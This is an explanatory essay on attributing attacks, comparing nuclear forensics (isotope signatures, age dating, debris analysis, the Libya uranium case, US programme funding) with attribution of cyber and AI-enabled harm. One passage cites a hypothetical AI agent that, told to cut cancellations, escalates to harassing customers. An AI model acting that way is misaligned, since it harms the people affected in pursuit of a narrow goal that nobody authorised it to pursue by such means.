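# Attributing attacks: nuclear forensics compared with AI-enabled harm

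## Why does deterrence by punishment depend on knowing who attacked?

Deterrence means preventing an attack by persuading the would-be attacker that it would not be worthwhile. Attribution means identifying who is responsible for an attack, by tracing it from the tool or material used to the people who carried it out and any state or organisation behind them. The most common deterrent threat is retaliation, which a government can carry out only if it knows whom to punish. During the Cold War, when people feared a salvo of missiles, few doubted that the victim would know who had launched it. It is harder to identify who sent a nuclear bomb in a shipping container, or who launched a cyberattack through a stranger's hijacked computer. Artificial intelligence complicates attribution further, because software can now carry out much of an attack itself, sometimes without anyone having told it to.

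### Punishment and denial

Deterrence by punishment means threatening an attacker with consequences afterwards, such as air strikes, sanctions or prison. Deterrence by denial means making an attack too unlikely to succeed to be worth trying. A bank that relies on punishment has to identify robbers to prosecute them, while a good vault deters by denial even if nobody ever learns who the robber is.

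In *Deterrence and Dissuasion in Cyberspace* (2017), the political scientist Joseph Nye explains why many people came to treat "deterrence" as a synonym for punishment. Defending a country against a nuclear attack was so difficult that denial lost most of its importance in the nuclear era, and deterrence had to rely mainly on the threat of retaliation. Cyberattacks made denial important again, largely because of doubts about attribution.

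The best-known statement of those doubts is William Lynn's *Defending a New Domain* (2010), an article he wrote as US deputy secretary of defense. Lynn observed that a missile "comes with a return address", while a computer virus generally does not. Attacks often come from hijacked servers in neutral countries, and the forensic work "may take months, if identification is possible at all". Even correct identification may not help much, because a terrorist group may own nothing worth striking. Lynn concluded that deterrence in cyberspace would have to rely more on denying attackers benefits than on retaliating against them. When he unveiled the Pentagon's first cyberspace strategy in 2011, he repeated the line about the return address but added that the United States was getting much better at identifying attackers, according to *Ambiguous Attacks* in Air & Space Forces Magazine.

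Lynn's contrast is between means of delivery. A smuggled nuclear bomb would not reveal who sent it either. But nuclear investigators have a short list of suspects. Nye points out that only nine states possess nuclear weapons, and that specialists know the isotopic make-up of their materials relatively well. By contrast, any number of people can write or buy a few lines of malicious code.

### Four questions inside "who did it?"

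Attribution involves four questions: whether there was an attack at all, what the attacker used, who operated it, and who, if anyone, sponsored the attack. A sponsor is a state or organisation that ordered the attack, supplied it or knowingly sheltered the people who carried it out.

In *Attribution of Malicious Cyber Incidents*, Herbert Lin (2016) invents a case in which the question of who attacked has very different answers. An intruder takes control of a Defense Department computer in San Francisco. The traffic comes from a computer in Arkansas that belongs to Karen, who is 84, but George has broken into her machine from a computer in Greece. George is a Chinese citizen and a member of a Russian crime group. The head of the group is a close friend of a senior officer in the FSB, Russia's security service. Over dinner two weeks earlier, the officer had complained to him about some activity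 at a Defense Department site in San Francisco, though neither man mentioned hacking.

To answer the first question, investigators have to rule out a software fault or a user's mistake. Technical forensics is most useful for the second, where it can trace the path from San Francisco to Arkansas and perhaps on to Greece. The third is harder, because although logs may show that somebody used George's account, a thief could have taken his password. Lin compares this to knowing whose car killed a pedestrian without knowing who was driving. On the fourth, Lin thinks one could make a plausible case against Greece, China, the crime group or Russia. Forensic data can't settle which of them is responsible, because that depends on legal and political judgments about what counts as responsibility.

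How many of the four questions a government needs to answer depends on what it wants to do. To block the traffic, it only needs to identify the machine, and to arrest the intruder, it needs to identify George. To retaliate against a state, it needs to identify the sponsor, the answer with the least technical evidence. The United States faced this problem in the early 2000s, after hackers took Army helicopter specifications and Air Force flight-planning software in a series of intrusions known as Titan Rain. Experts suspected the Chinese government, but the hackers could have been Chinese civilians acting alone, or another country could have laid a false trail. Kellogg Insight's *How Governments Can Better Defend Themselves Against Cyberattacks* (2018) says the United States did not retaliate because of that uncertainty.

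### Three ways to get it wrong

Baliga, Bueno de Mesquita and Wolitzky (2020), in *Deterrence with Imperfect Attribution*, sort the victim's possible mistakes into three kinds.

A detection failure occurs when the victim does not notice an attack. Something close to this happened at Iran's Natanz nuclear site, where the Stuxnet worm made centrifuges malfunction for more than a year while the Iranians suspected faulty parts, incompetent engineering or domestic sabotage.

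A false alarm occurs when someone believes an attack took place but none did. For example, a government might blame its neighbour when a botched software update shuts down the country's hospitals during a border crisis. In 2018, the US Democratic National Committee told the FBI about an apparent Russian attempt on its voter database, but the activity was a simulated attack by hackers whom the Michigan Democratic Party had hired.

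Misidentification means blaming the wrong party for a real attack. For example, a criminal gang might rob a central bank with tools copied from a hostile state's spies, and the bank's government might then punish that state. If the gang chose those tools to shift the blame, the attack would also be a false flag. Misidentification can also happen without deception. In 1998 the US Defense Department attributed intrusions into its networks to Iraq and sent a strike team to Abu Dhabi, where the traffic seemed to originate. The culprits were three teenagers in San Francisco and Israel.

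### The arithmetic of a threat

A simple formula shows how these mistakes weaken a threat. Let B be the benefit the attacker expects and C the penalty the victim would impose, in the same units. Let q be the chance that punishment follows if the attacker goes ahead, and q₀ the chance that punishment falls on it even though it stayed innocent. Attacking is then worth B − Cq on average. Holding back is worth −Cq₀, which is below zero whenever the innocent run some risk. The threat deters when holding back is the better of the two, that is, when

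$$B < C(q - q_0)$$

Baliga and colleagues derive this condition for states, with the penalty fixed at 1. Economists had already found the same logic in criminal law. Polinsky and Shavell (2008), in *law, public enforcement of*, show that acquitting the guilty weakens deterrence by lowering the expected penalty for crime, and that convicting the innocent also weakens it by lowering the reward for obeying the law.

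Take an attack worth 10 to the attacker and a penalty of 40.

| Chance of punishment after attacking (q) | Chance of punishment while innocent (q₀) | Expected extra penalty, 40 × (q − q₀) | Does it deter? | Penalty needed to deter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0 | 36 | Yes | above about 11 |
| 0.3 | 0 | 12 | Yes | above about 33 |
| 0.3 | 0.15 | 6 | No | above about 67 |

In the middle row, the attacker escapes punishment seven times in ten, but the threat still works because the penalty is four times the prize. q can fall to 0.3 even when the victim is reasonably good at identifying attackers. A victim that notices 80% of attacks, names the right culprit in three quarters of those, and acts in half of the cases it has solved will punish 30% of attacks (0.8 × 0.75 × 0.5 = 0.3).

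In the last row, the victim is just as good at catching the guilty, but it also punishes the innocent 15% of the time. This halves the extra loss a country can expect from attacking, from 12 to 6, and deterrence fails. A harsher penalty could restore deterrence. This follows an old rule that a fine should equal the harm divided by the probability of catching the offender, which Polinsky and Shavell trace to Jeremy Bentham in 1789. Here the penalty would have to rise above 67, but at 67 an innocent country can expect to lose about 10, as much as the whole prize from attacking. If q₀ equals q, so that innocent and guilty countries are equally likely to be punished, no penalty of any size will deter.

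In the formula, q₀ should include false alarms, meaning punishment for an attack that nobody made, but not the risk of being blamed for someone else's attack. Lando (2004) explains why in *Does Wrongful Conviction Lower Deterrence?* Someone who decides not to rob a bank may still go to prison for another person's robbery, but he runs that risk whether or not he robs one himself. The risk therefore adds the same amount to q and q₀ and cancels out. If a state runs a 5% risk of being blamed for other countries' attacks, the last row becomes 0.35 minus 0.20, and the difference is still 0.15.

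Misidentification weakens deterrence mainly because the real attacker may go unpunished when the victim blames somebody else. Lando expects the other effects to be small, largely because so many people share the risk of a wrongful conviction. That reasoning probably doesn't apply well to states. When only a handful of states could have mounted an attack, each carries a large share of the suspicion, and one state's behaviour changes how guilty the others look. Working out these effects requires a model with several attackers.

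Denial lowers B, on the other side of the formula. If better defences stop half of all attempts, an attack worth 10 is worth only 5 on average. The weak threat in the last row, with an expected punishment of 6, is then enough to deter, even though the victim is no better at identifying attackers.

### Speed, confidence and proof

Deterrence depends on the attacker's own estimate of the chance that it will be identified. Nye notes that an attacker knows what it did but cannot be sure how good the victim's forensics and intelligence are. Some deterrence can therefore survive poor attribution, while even an excellent attribution capability does not deter attackers who are unaware of it. This is presumably why Leon Panetta, the US defense secretary, announced in 2012 that "the United States has the capacity to locate" potential aggressors.

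Nye also writes of a "deterrent premium" on fast attribution. Prompt retaliation can interrupt an attack that is still under way, and it leaves the attacker less time to enjoy the gains. However, faster attribution is less accurate. Lin warns that early judgements are generally less believable than later ones because they rest on less information. After hackers stole 76 million addresses from the bank JPMorgan Chase, many people blamed Russia, but by 2015 the US Justice Department had identified the culprits as a criminal gang led by two Israelis and an American.

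A government that fears hitting the wrong country will hold back until it is fairly sure who attacked, and q falls each time it holds back. The fear is reasonable, because a third party may be trying to start a war between two others. The government does not need proof that would satisfy a court, and it can draw on spies and intercepted messages as well as technical traces.

Allies and voters are harder to convince, since they may want to see the evidence before they accept that retaliation is just. When North Korea attacked Sony Pictures in 2014, the US government at first tried not to disclose how it knew who was responsible, and many technical experts did not believe its attribution. The doubts faded after a press leak suggested that American intelligence had access to North Korean networks, but the leak also exposed a sensitive source. Revealing a source to persuade the public may make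 it unavailable for the next case.

### Agents, operators and providers

Attacks that use AI involve new parties. An AI agent is an AI system that uses software tools to take a series of actions in pursuit of a task, such as browsing websites, sending messages, or writing and running programs. Its operator is the person or organisation that sets it running. Many of the most capable agents depend on a model provider, a company such as OpenAI, Anthropic or Google that runs the model on its own computers and lets others use it. Chocron, Gressel and colleagues (2026) point out in *Who Owns This Agent?* that neither the victim nor the provider has all the evidence, because the victim sees what the agent did in the outside world while the provider sees whose account was behind it. If the operator runs an open-weight model, which anyone can download, on private machines, there are no provider logs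 to search.

The four questions still apply. *Democratic Accountability for Autonomous Systems* (2026) divides responsibility for an AI-initiated cyber operation in much the same way, into whose system acted, who deployed it and who commanded the deployment, and argues that answering one does not settle the others. With agents, though, the last question may have no answer. Chocron and colleagues imagine a company that tells an agent to reduce cancellations. The agent finds that guilt-laden messages work and escalates until it is harassing customers. The agent has an operator, but nobody decided to harass anyone. The formula has no obvious place for such a case, because B is a gain that somebody weighed before choosing to attack.

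## What can nuclear forensics tell about a bomb or seized material?

Nuclear forensics is the analysis of nuclear material or bomb debris to learn what it is and where it came from. The main evidence is a sample's isotopic signature, the proportions of isotopes in it, which reflect how and when the material was made. Scientists can usually tell whether an explosion was nuclear and what the attacker used, and they can often narrow down which plants could have produced the material. Police and intelligence agencies have to find out who built or carried the bomb and whether a government helped them.

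### Isotopes, enrichment and plutonium

Isotopes are atoms of the same element that differ slightly in weight. More than 99% of natural uranium is uranium-238, about 0.7% is uranium-235, and roughly one atom in 18,000 is uranium-234. A uranium bomb needs a high share of uranium-235, whose atoms split easily and keep a chain reaction going. Weapons programmes therefore enrich uranium, which means raising its share of uranium-235, often to more than 90%. Isotopes of one element behave almost identically chemically, so enrichment plants separate them by weight. The plants turn the uranium into a gas, uranium hexafluoride, and either spin it in centrifuges or force it through porous barriers, a method called gaseous diffusion.

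Plutonium hardly exists in nature, so weapons programmes make it in reactors. When uranium-238 absorbs a neutron it becomes uranium-239, which soon decays into neptunium-239 and then plutonium-239. If the fuel stays in the reactor, some of the plutonium-239 absorbs another neutron and becomes plutonium-240. Further neutrons turn some of that into plutonium-241 and plutonium-242. Plutonium-240 is undesirable in a bomb, so weapons programmes take the fuel out early. A chemical plant then dissolves the fuel and extracts the plutonium, a step called reprocessing.

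### What isotopes and impurities show

*Nuclear Forensics*, published by the American Physical Society and AAAS in 2008, is a detailed public account of the technical work. Several veterans of the US weapons laboratories helped write it.

The share of uranium-234 in natural uranium depends partly on the mine it came from. It typically varies by about 10% either way, so it can point towards certain mines or rule them out. It is a rough guide, because ores from one region can differ from each other as much as ores from different regions. Enriching the uranium or using it in a reactor would most likely destroy this signature.

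Uranium-236 is more useful in bomb material. It forms in reactors and is practically absent from ore, so finding it in highly enriched uranium means someone used the uranium in a reactor before enriching it. The United States and Russia produced most of their bomb material this way to save ore, and Pakistan may have done the same. In the physicists' simulations, weapon-grade uranium made from fresh ore had no uranium-236, while material made from reprocessed uranium had more than 1%. Finding uranium-236 therefore points to a country that was also producing plutonium, which shortens the list of suspects a good deal.

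It is much harder to tell how a country enriched its uranium. Centrifuges and gaseous diffusion separate isotopes by different physical means, but they leave similar traces. An enrichment plant sends the gas through many linked stages, and mixing between the stages removes most of the difference.

The ratio of plutonium-240 to plutonium-239 shows how heavily the reactor used the fuel. It is about 0.06 in weapon-grade plutonium with 93.8% plutonium-239, and far higher in plutonium from ordinary power-station fuel, which stays in the reactor for years. Other isotopes help identify the type of reactor. Plutonium-238, for example, indicates how fast the neutrons were moving, and with the right combination of ratios analysts can distinguish a fast-breeder reactor from an ordinary power reactor.

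Reactors that countries built specifically to make bomb material are harder to tell apart. The physicists simulated three designs: the early American reactors at Hanford, the British reactors at Calder Hall, which North Korea later imitated, and a Canadian design called NRX, which India and Pakistan adapted. At the same 93.8% purity, they could pick out the Calder Hall plutonium, but plutonium from Hanford and NRX was virtually identical. Russia and China also reportedly built near-copies of the Hanford reactors. An analyst who relied on simulations alone could therefore be left with five suspects: the United States, Russia, China, India and Pakistan.

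Impurities can further narrow the possible sources. Iron and chromium may come from stainless steel tools, and calcium or chlorine from a water-based cleaning process. Traces of tributyl phosphate, a solvent, suggest a reprocessing plant. Isotopes of oxygen, strontium and lead vary from place to place, so they can be clues to where the material was processed. The dimensions of a reactor fuel pellet often match only one type of reactor. Police can also look for ordinary evidence on the container, such as fingerprints, fibres and soil.

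### Working out the age

Radioactive decay lets analysts calculate when somebody last purified a sample. Half of any quantity of plutonium-241 decays into americium-241 in about 14.3 years. Purification removes the americium, and new americium then builds up at a known rate.

Suppose a freshly purified sample contains N atoms of plutonium-241. After t years, Ne^(−λt) of them remain, where λ is the natural logarithm of 2 divided by the half-life, or about 0.0485 per year. The rest have become americium. Dividing the americium by the remaining plutonium-241 cancels N, so the analyst does not need to know how much there was to begin with:

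$$\frac{\text{americium-241}}{\text{plutonium-241}} = \frac{1 - e^{-\lambda t}}{e^{-\lambda t}} = e^{0.0485t} - 1$$

If the laboratory measures a ratio of 1.6, then e^(0.0485t) is 2.6, and

$$t = \frac{\ln 2.6}{0.0485} \approx 19.7 \text{ years}$$

If a sample of plutonium was last purified about 20 years ago, a country that opened its first reprocessing plant ten years ago could not have purified it.

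The calculation ignores the decay of americium-241. This makes the sample look only about three months too young, because americium-241 has a half-life of more than 400 years. More importantly, the calculation assumes that the purification removed all the americium. If the plant left behind one atom of americium for every ten of plutonium-241, the sample would look about two years too old.

The American Physical Society and AAAS group notes that the americium method often overestimates the age of American weapon-grade plutonium, apparently because the last purification left some americium in the metal. Analysts can check the result against other pairs of isotopes, such as plutonium-239 and the uranium-235 it decays into. A sample of mixed uranium and plutonium isotopes may offer as many as a dozen such pairs. If they all give the same age, the purification was probably complete.

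Uranium decays so slowly that dating it takes much finer measurement. In 20 years, only about 57 in every million atoms of uranium-234 turn into thorium-230, the product analysts look for.

All of these methods give the time since the last purification, so a thief or a government could make the material look newer by purifying it again. A government could also mix batches to confuse investigators. North Korea tried this with plutonium from separate reprocessing campaigns, and international inspectors noticed. The physicists thought most such tricks were more likely to delay an investigation or make the forensic results less useful than to lead investigators to the wrong culprit. Framing another country convincingly would be difficult, because the isotopes, impurities and ages would all have to match that country's material.

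### Seized material and bomb debris

In the 15 years or so before 2008, police and border officials around the world seized more than 17 kilograms of highly enriched uranium and 400 grams of plutonium. Seized material keeps its original chemical and physical form, and analysis is seldom urgent when the amounts are small. On a commonly accepted timetable, a laboratory weighs and photographs the material and takes its first radiation measurements within 24 hours. It measures the isotopes more precisely within a week, and works on trace impurities and chemical separations within a month.

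A nuclear explosion destroys much of this evidence. It turns the bomb into a very hot plasma, which then cools and condenses onto dust and melted rock. The fuel's shape, crystal structure and surface finish are lost, along with any fingerprints. Some impurities survive, but material from the surroundings contaminates them. The explosion also changes the isotopes, because it splits part of the fuel and exposes the rest to neutrons. Analysts therefore have to infer the bomb's original contents from the debris.

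Debris from a nuclear explosion contains evidence about the bomb. When uranium or plutonium atoms split, they leave lighter radioactive atoms called fission products. The two fuels produce somewhat different mixtures of these, so the mixture helps show which fuel the bomb used. Analysts can also work out what fraction of the fuel split by comparing the fission products with the unsplit fuel. A low fraction suggests a crude or faulty design. Signs of tritium or very energetic neutrons suggest a thermonuclear reaction, which is beyond the reach of an amateur bomb maker.

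The number of split atoms also determines the yield, which is the explosion's energy and is usually given as a weight of TNT. Splitting about 57 grams of uranium or plutonium releases a kiloton. Seismic stations and satellites provide separate estimates of the yield much sooner.

The laboratory needs only a billionth of the bomb's fission fragments, according to the American Physical Society and AAAS report. A 10-kiloton bomb splits a little over half a kilogram of fuel, so that would be about half a millionth of a gram.

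Getting a representative sample of bomb debris is harder than getting enough debris. As the fireball cools, elements with high boiling points condense first, while more volatile ones tend to stay in the drifting cloud. A sample from one place can therefore contain elements in different proportions from the debris as a whole. Collection teams need debris from several places on the ground, and aircraft have to sample the cloud. Radiation limits how long the ground teams can stay, and the crater may be too radioactive to enter for some time.

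The physicists estimated how long it would take to answer each question:

| Question | Estimated time |
|---|---|
| Was the explosion nuclear? | An hour or less |
| How large was it? | Hours |
| Did the bomb use uranium, plutonium or both? | Hours to days |
| What isotopes did the fuel contain? | Several days after samples reach the laboratory |
| How old was the fuel, and how did somebody produce it? | A week to months |
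| What was the bomb's design? | Weeks to months |

These estimates assume that trained people and equipment are ready and can get to the site. The later steps are slow partly because scientists work in rounds, feeding early measurements into computer models of possible bombs and using the results to decide what to measure next. The National Academies, which advise the US government on science, noted in 2010 that even when the United States studied its own test explosions, some measurements were quick but full results took longer.

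A president would be under pressure to act well before the analysis was finished. Confident results may take weeks, according to The National Interest's *The Evolving Missions of Technical Nuclear Forensics*, but policymakers would urgently want to know whether a hostile state had supplied the material. The physicists feared that this pressure could lead to a mistaken or opportunistic accusation.

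The best-known success of debris analysis involved an easier problem. In August 1949 the Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb without announcing it. Tilden recounts in *Nuclear Forensics and Deterrence* that a few days later, a US Air Force weather plane on a routine flight from Japan to Alaska carried filters to catch radioactive dust. Scientists who studied the debris concluded that there had been an atomic explosion, and President Truman announced the news several weeks after the test.

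The Americans did not need a sample of Soviet plutonium to work out who was responsible, because only the United States had tested an atomic bomb before and the Soviet Union was the obvious candidate to be next. They needed to find out whether a test had taken place. After an unclaimed nuclear explosion in a city today, it would be clear within an hour that a bomb had gone off, and the hard part would be identifying its source among many possibilities.

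### A signature needs something to match

An isotopic signature, like a fingerprint, identifies a source only if there is something known to match it against. An analyst might conclude from measurements alone that a sample is weapon-grade plutonium that was made in a reactor fuelled with natural uranium and last purified 20 years ago. But to identify the plant it came from, the analyst needs a sample from that plant, or at least a reliable record of the composition of its material.

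Simulations can fill some gaps in the records, but the overlap between the Hanford and NRX designs shows their limits. Real samples are more distinctive because they reflect choices that outsiders can't easily guess, such as how long the operator left fuel in the reactor. A useful simulation of highly enriched uranium would require nearly complete knowledge of the enrichment plant and how its operators ran it.

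Physical samples are also better than a database alone, because investigators who find an unusual impurity can test archived samples for it even if nobody measured it at the time. But in 2008 the collections were patchy. The International Atomic Energy Agency, the UN-linked body that inspects civilian nuclear sites, had a limited database and promised its member states confidentiality. An institute in Karlsruhe and a Russian institute shared another small database, and different US agencies had their own.

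Fuel companies treat the exact composition of their products as a trade secret, and Russia classifies the isotopic make-up of its weapon-grade plutonium. But the material governments keep from inspectors includes the kinds a terrorist would most want.

The American scientists Michael May, Jay Davis and Raymond Jeanloz suggested a partial solution. A country could submit a hash of its data, a short code that a computer calculates from a record and that is very hard to turn back into the original. Investigators would calculate a code from the debris in the same way and look for a match, so the country would not have to publish the composition. Since a tiny difference in the data produces a completely different code, everyone would have to agree in advance how to round and format the measurements. The bigger obstacle is persuading governments to take part. One incentive is that a country with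 samples on file could quickly clear itself of a false accusation.

Even an incomplete database can help rule countries out. But elimination identifies the source only if the list of suspects is complete, which was the weakness in a well-known case from Libya.

### Libya's uranium

In January 2004, after giving up its nuclear weapons programme, Libya handed the United States 1.87 tons of uranium hexafluoride. Pakistan at first seemed the likely source, according to an Associated Press report on CBS News, because it was the main country implicated in a nuclear black market that had supplied several governments. Diplomats then told the AP that the evidence increasingly pointed to North Korea, although they could not yet rule out other sources.

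By February 2005, Oak Ridge National Laboratory in Tennessee had tested the material for months and concluded that it did not come from Pakistan or other suspect countries, according to a New York Times story reposted by Electricity Forum as *Tests Said to Tie Deal on Uranium to North Korea*. The story reported that the United States had no known sample of North Korean uranium to compare it with, so the laboratory identified North Korea as the source by eliminating the alternatives. One official was sure "with a certainty of 90 percent or better" that the material was North Korean.

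A made-up example shows how much such a conclusion depends on what analysts believed beforehand. Suppose they start with a 50% chance that the uranium came from a country whose samples they have, a 45% chance that it came from North Korea and a 5% chance that it came from anywhere else. Testing rules out the countries with samples. North Korea now accounts for 45 of the remaining 50 points, or 90%. If the analysts had started with 35% for North Korea and 15% for anywhere else, they would be 70% sure after the same laboratory results. To reach 90% by this method, they must already think North Korea is nine times as likely as all the other unsampled sources combined.

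Other sources were also plausible. A reader commenting on Arms Control Wonk's *More on North Korea and Libya* pointed out that Soviet plants might have mixed ore from several countries, such as Hungary, Czechoslovakia and Kazakhstan. The uranium-234 content of such a blend might not match that of any single country's ore, so an analyst could rule out each country individually even if the uranium came from a mix of their ores.

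American officials also had evidence from the containers. The Washington Times (2005) reported that an Energy Department assessment had found radioactive traces on several canisters and linked them to Yongbyon, North Korea's main nuclear site. An analysis from the Carnegie Endowment (2005), a Washington think tank, identified the traces as plutonium. Plutonium probably allowed a better comparison than uranium, because international inspectors had already analysed North Korean plutonium. But contamination shows where a canister has been, and somebody could have filled it elsewhere.

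In *Not So Fast*, Wolfsthal judged the link between Libya and North Korea "tenuous, based on what is publicly known", which seems fair. The two kinds of evidence supported each other, and North Korea was a reasonable suspect. But even if the uranium was North Korean, a middleman might have bought it and sold it to Libya.

### The American programme in 2021

In a 2019 law, the US Congress ordered a review of the country's nuclear forensics. The resulting National Academies report, *Restoring and Improving Nuclear Forensics to Support Attribution and Deterrence* (2021), found that the programme had improved substantially between 2010 and the end of 2016. Laboratories had better techniques, and debris analysis teams had saved time by doing some tasks in parallel.

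In 2017 and 2018, according to the National Academies, the Department of Homeland Security and the Pentagon's Defense Threat Reduction Agency cut their funding for forensics. Some agency leaders stopped taking an active part. When the National Academies committee began gathering facts, it found that the programme's actual organisation no longer matched the official documents. It warned that American capabilities would atrophy without consistent support from the White House, Congress and the agencies.

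Many of the problems came from dividing one job among several agencies. No single body set spending priorities, and each department wrote its own requirements. Agencies were willing to pay for a particular analysis but not for the staff and buildings it required, which a senior official had compared to wanting to buy wine by the glass when somebody first has to build the winery. The National Academies committee met only a few people who could describe how a working system should fit together.

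Information-sharing was another weakness. The relevant databases have different levels and types of classification, and several people assured the committee that in an emergency "the walls would come down". The committee thought it would be a mistake to count on this and recommended practising on the real computer systems with dummy data. It also found that laboratories calculated and expressed uncertainty in different ways, so a president with no scientific training could easily misread the results.

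The committee recommended that an Energy Department expert always accompany the Army team that collects debris from the ground. At the time, such experts were available but optional. Poorly chosen samples can spoil every later step, even in a good laboratory.

The committee also wanted a new programme to study foreign nuclear materials and fill the databases, partly by analysing a backlog of samples from old weapons tests. It called a complete worldwide collection "impossible and unnecessary", but hoped that a better understanding of production methods would help scientists predict the signatures they lacked. This may work for some materials, but the 2008 simulations suggest that it will be difficult for weapon-grade plutonium and highly enriched uranium, the materials that matter most.

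Staffing was a long-standing worry. In 2008, only about 35 to 50 scientists worked on nuclear forensics at the US national laboratories, and the physicists expected a third to a half of them to retire within 10 to 15 years. American universities were awarding fewer than six doctorates a year in radiochemistry, the most relevant subject. The Department of Homeland Security set up a graduate fellowship but stopped recruiting for it in 2015. The department believed it had met its hiring target and pointed to one graduate who could not find a job in the programme. The committee found the decision surprising because experienced staff continue to retire or move to other work.

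### Funding, staff and databases since then

On 19 January 2021, while the committee's report was in review, President Trump signed a memorandum that gave several of Homeland Security's forensic duties to the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the part of the Energy Department that maintains the country's nuclear weapons. The committee had wanted clearer leadership and welcomed the change.

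The Department of Energy's *Defense Nuclear Nonproliferation*, a budget document for the 2027 financial year, shows what happened to the money:

| Budget line | 2025 | 2026 | Request for 2027 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forensic operations and readiness | $62.9 million | $62.9 million | $83.3 million |
| Forensic research and development | $37.8 million | $37.8 million | $30.0 million |
| Total | $100.7 million | $100.7 million | $113.3 million |

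Funding was flat from 2025 to 2026, a small cut after inflation. For 2027 the department asked Congress for about 13% more overall, with more for operations but less for research. The extra money would pay for more trained responders at the national laboratories and for portable versions of laboratory instruments, which could produce useful results earlier.

Cutting research by a fifth may make the staffing problem worse. Forensic scientists spend very little of their time on real incidents, so research keeps their skills sharp and attracts new people, as the National Academies committee had emphasised. The NNSA still supports training, however. In 2026 it invited universities to apply for up to $25 million for basic research in nuclear forensics. The money is for one group of universities over five years, according to the procurement site Govly. The New Jersey Institute of Technology's notice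 of the competition, *Consortium for Nuclear Forensics*, lists training scientists and engineers as a secondary benefit.

The NNSA as a whole has been losing people. The Department of Energy's (2025) budget request for 2026 planned for 2,003 federal employees at the agency and expected to reshape the workforce partly through attrition and job reductions. By April 2026 the agency was trying to rebuild, and its head, Brandon Williams, told lawmakers that it would hire about 100 federal employees (Salem, 2026, *NNSA Williams*). These figures are only weak evidence about forensics because they cover the whole agency and exclude the contractors who do most of the scientific work at the laboratories.

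The emergency teams show more direct evidence of strain. The NNSA postponed some training for its Nuclear Emergency Support Team, the experts who respond to nuclear incidents, in the 2026 financial year. The Department of Energy expected the team to return to full readiness only in the middle of the 2027 financial year, around spring 2027.

The department is also still building a National Nuclear Materials Archive, where scientists identify, analyse and preserve important old and new samples. This work is unlikely to end soon, because companies are developing small modular reactors and new kinds of fuel. The department wants to study their signatures and add them to the archive before any of the material goes missing.

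## Could a state give terrorists a nuclear weapon and stay anonymous?

A government that wanted to destroy an enemy's city without suffering retaliation might give terrorists a bomb and deny involvement. The risk of such a handoff was a central argument for invading Iraq in 2003, and later for attacking Iran's nuclear programme. In *Why States Won't Give Nuclear Weapons to Terrorists*, the political scientists Lieber and Press (2013) argue that the plan would almost certainly fail because the victim would find out which state had supplied the bomb.

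They argue that a leader who didn't care about retaliation could attack directly, with missiles or special forces. Giving terrorists the weapon makes sense only for a leader who fears retaliation and expects to escape it by staying anonymous. If the victim would probably trace the bomb, giving it to terrorists is as dangerous as attacking directly. It may be more dangerous, because the terrorists could choose a different target or reveal where they got the weapon.

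### From the attack to the terrorist group

Terrorists have never set off a nuclear bomb, so Lieber and Press studied conventional attacks. They used the Global Terrorism Database (Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation, *New Study Downplays Threat of "Nuclear Handoff," But Nuclear Terrorism Threat Remains*, 2013). Their sample contained more than 18,000 attacks worldwide between 1998 and 2008 (The Wilson Quarterly, *Who's afraid of nuclear terrorism*, 2013). They sorted the attacks by death toll and location, and counted how often the perpetrators were identified. The overall rate was 40% to 45%, depending on how they coded the data (Leah, *Article Review 25*, 2013).

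| Attacks | Share with identified perpetrators |
|---|---|
| All attacks | 40–45% |
| Up to 4 deaths | 40% |
| More than 100 deaths | 73% |
| 10 or more deaths, in the United States or on a major ally's territory | 97% |

The last figure is 36 of 37 attacks. Lieber and Press think the rate rises with the death toll because governments put more resources into investigating deadlier attacks. A nuclear explosion would set off an unprecedented investigation, so they expect attribution to be easier still.

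With only 37 cases, the true rate could plausibly be as low as about 86%. A bigger uncertainty is why deadly attacks are easier to attribute. Killing a hundred people usually takes an organised group, and organised groups often want the credit. A reader of Lieber and Press's summary of their article on a political science blog asked how many of the attributions depended on the terrorists' own admissions. If many did, the 97% partly reflects how often terrorists want people to know what they did, but a group that had received a bomb in secret might have promised to keep quiet.

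Press had already given one counterexample in the same discussion, under *The Sham of All Fears*. The United States firmly attributed the attacks of 11 September 2001 to al-Qaeda well before the group claimed them.

### From the group to its sponsor

The 97% covers only the terrorist group. To get from the group to its sponsor, Lieber and Press rely on elimination.

The Belfer Center's *States Will Not Give Nuclear Weapons to Terrorists* assumes that a leader would choose the terrorists very carefully. The group would have to carry out a complex operation abroad and then keep the secret indefinitely, so the leader would want a long-standing partner with a record of success. For example, Pakistan would not entrust its future to Hezbollah, which Iran sponsors, and Iran would not entrust its survival to Lashkar-e-Taiba, which is based in Pakistan. Once investigators knew the group, they would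 therefore have a good idea of the sponsor.

There would be few suspects in any case. Lieber and Press counted six states that sponsored terrorist groups, and most of the groups had only one or two sponsors. In 2013 Pakistan was the only one of the six with a nuclear weapon or enough material to make one.

Some of the coding required judgement. Lieber and Press listed Iran as a sponsor of al-Qaeda, but a reader objected that Iran had only given some members occasional refuge. Press replied that it was a close call, and that they had included Iran because doing so made their argument harder to defend.

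Elimination works best when a government arms terrorists because they share an enemy, and less well when it wants money. Several analysts thought North Korea, which had nuclear weapons but was not among the six sponsors, was the most likely country to sell a bomb. Robert Gates, a former US defense secretary, described it as willing to "sell anything they have to anybody who has the cash to buy it", according to *Deterring Nuclear Terrorism* (Litwak, 2016). If the buyers had no earlier ties to North Korea, knowing who they were would not reveal the seller.

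Lieber and Press would presumably answer that no regime would stake its survival on customers it barely knew. That is probably right for a finished bomb. But North Korea secretly helped Syria build a reactor, and *Deterring State Sponsorship of Nuclear Terrorism* (Levi 2008) points out that the discovery shocked most observers. North Korea's leaders were evidently willing to run some risk of exposure.

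Isotope analysis plays only a supporting part in attribution. Governments have usually attributed terrorist attacks through phone intercepts, computer surveillance, informants, routine police work and tips from allies. Press complained that the debate in Washington focused too much on forensic databases and their gaps. Intelligence can make even an ambiguous laboratory result useful. If the plutonium could have come from any of five countries, but only one of them sponsors the bombers' group, investigators have a strong lead.

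### Destroyed evidence and stolen bombs

A nuclear explosion would destroy much of the evidence that investigators collect after an ordinary bombing. Lieber and Press reply that the victim would use money, threats and force to find the source quickly, and that other governments would help. Even hostile states would want to clear their names, as Iran and Pakistan did when they gave the United States intelligence after the September 11 attacks. Most informants and intercepted calls would also be outside the blast zone. This argument is persuasive, but greater effort doesn't guarantee success, and none of the attacks in the sample was nuclear.

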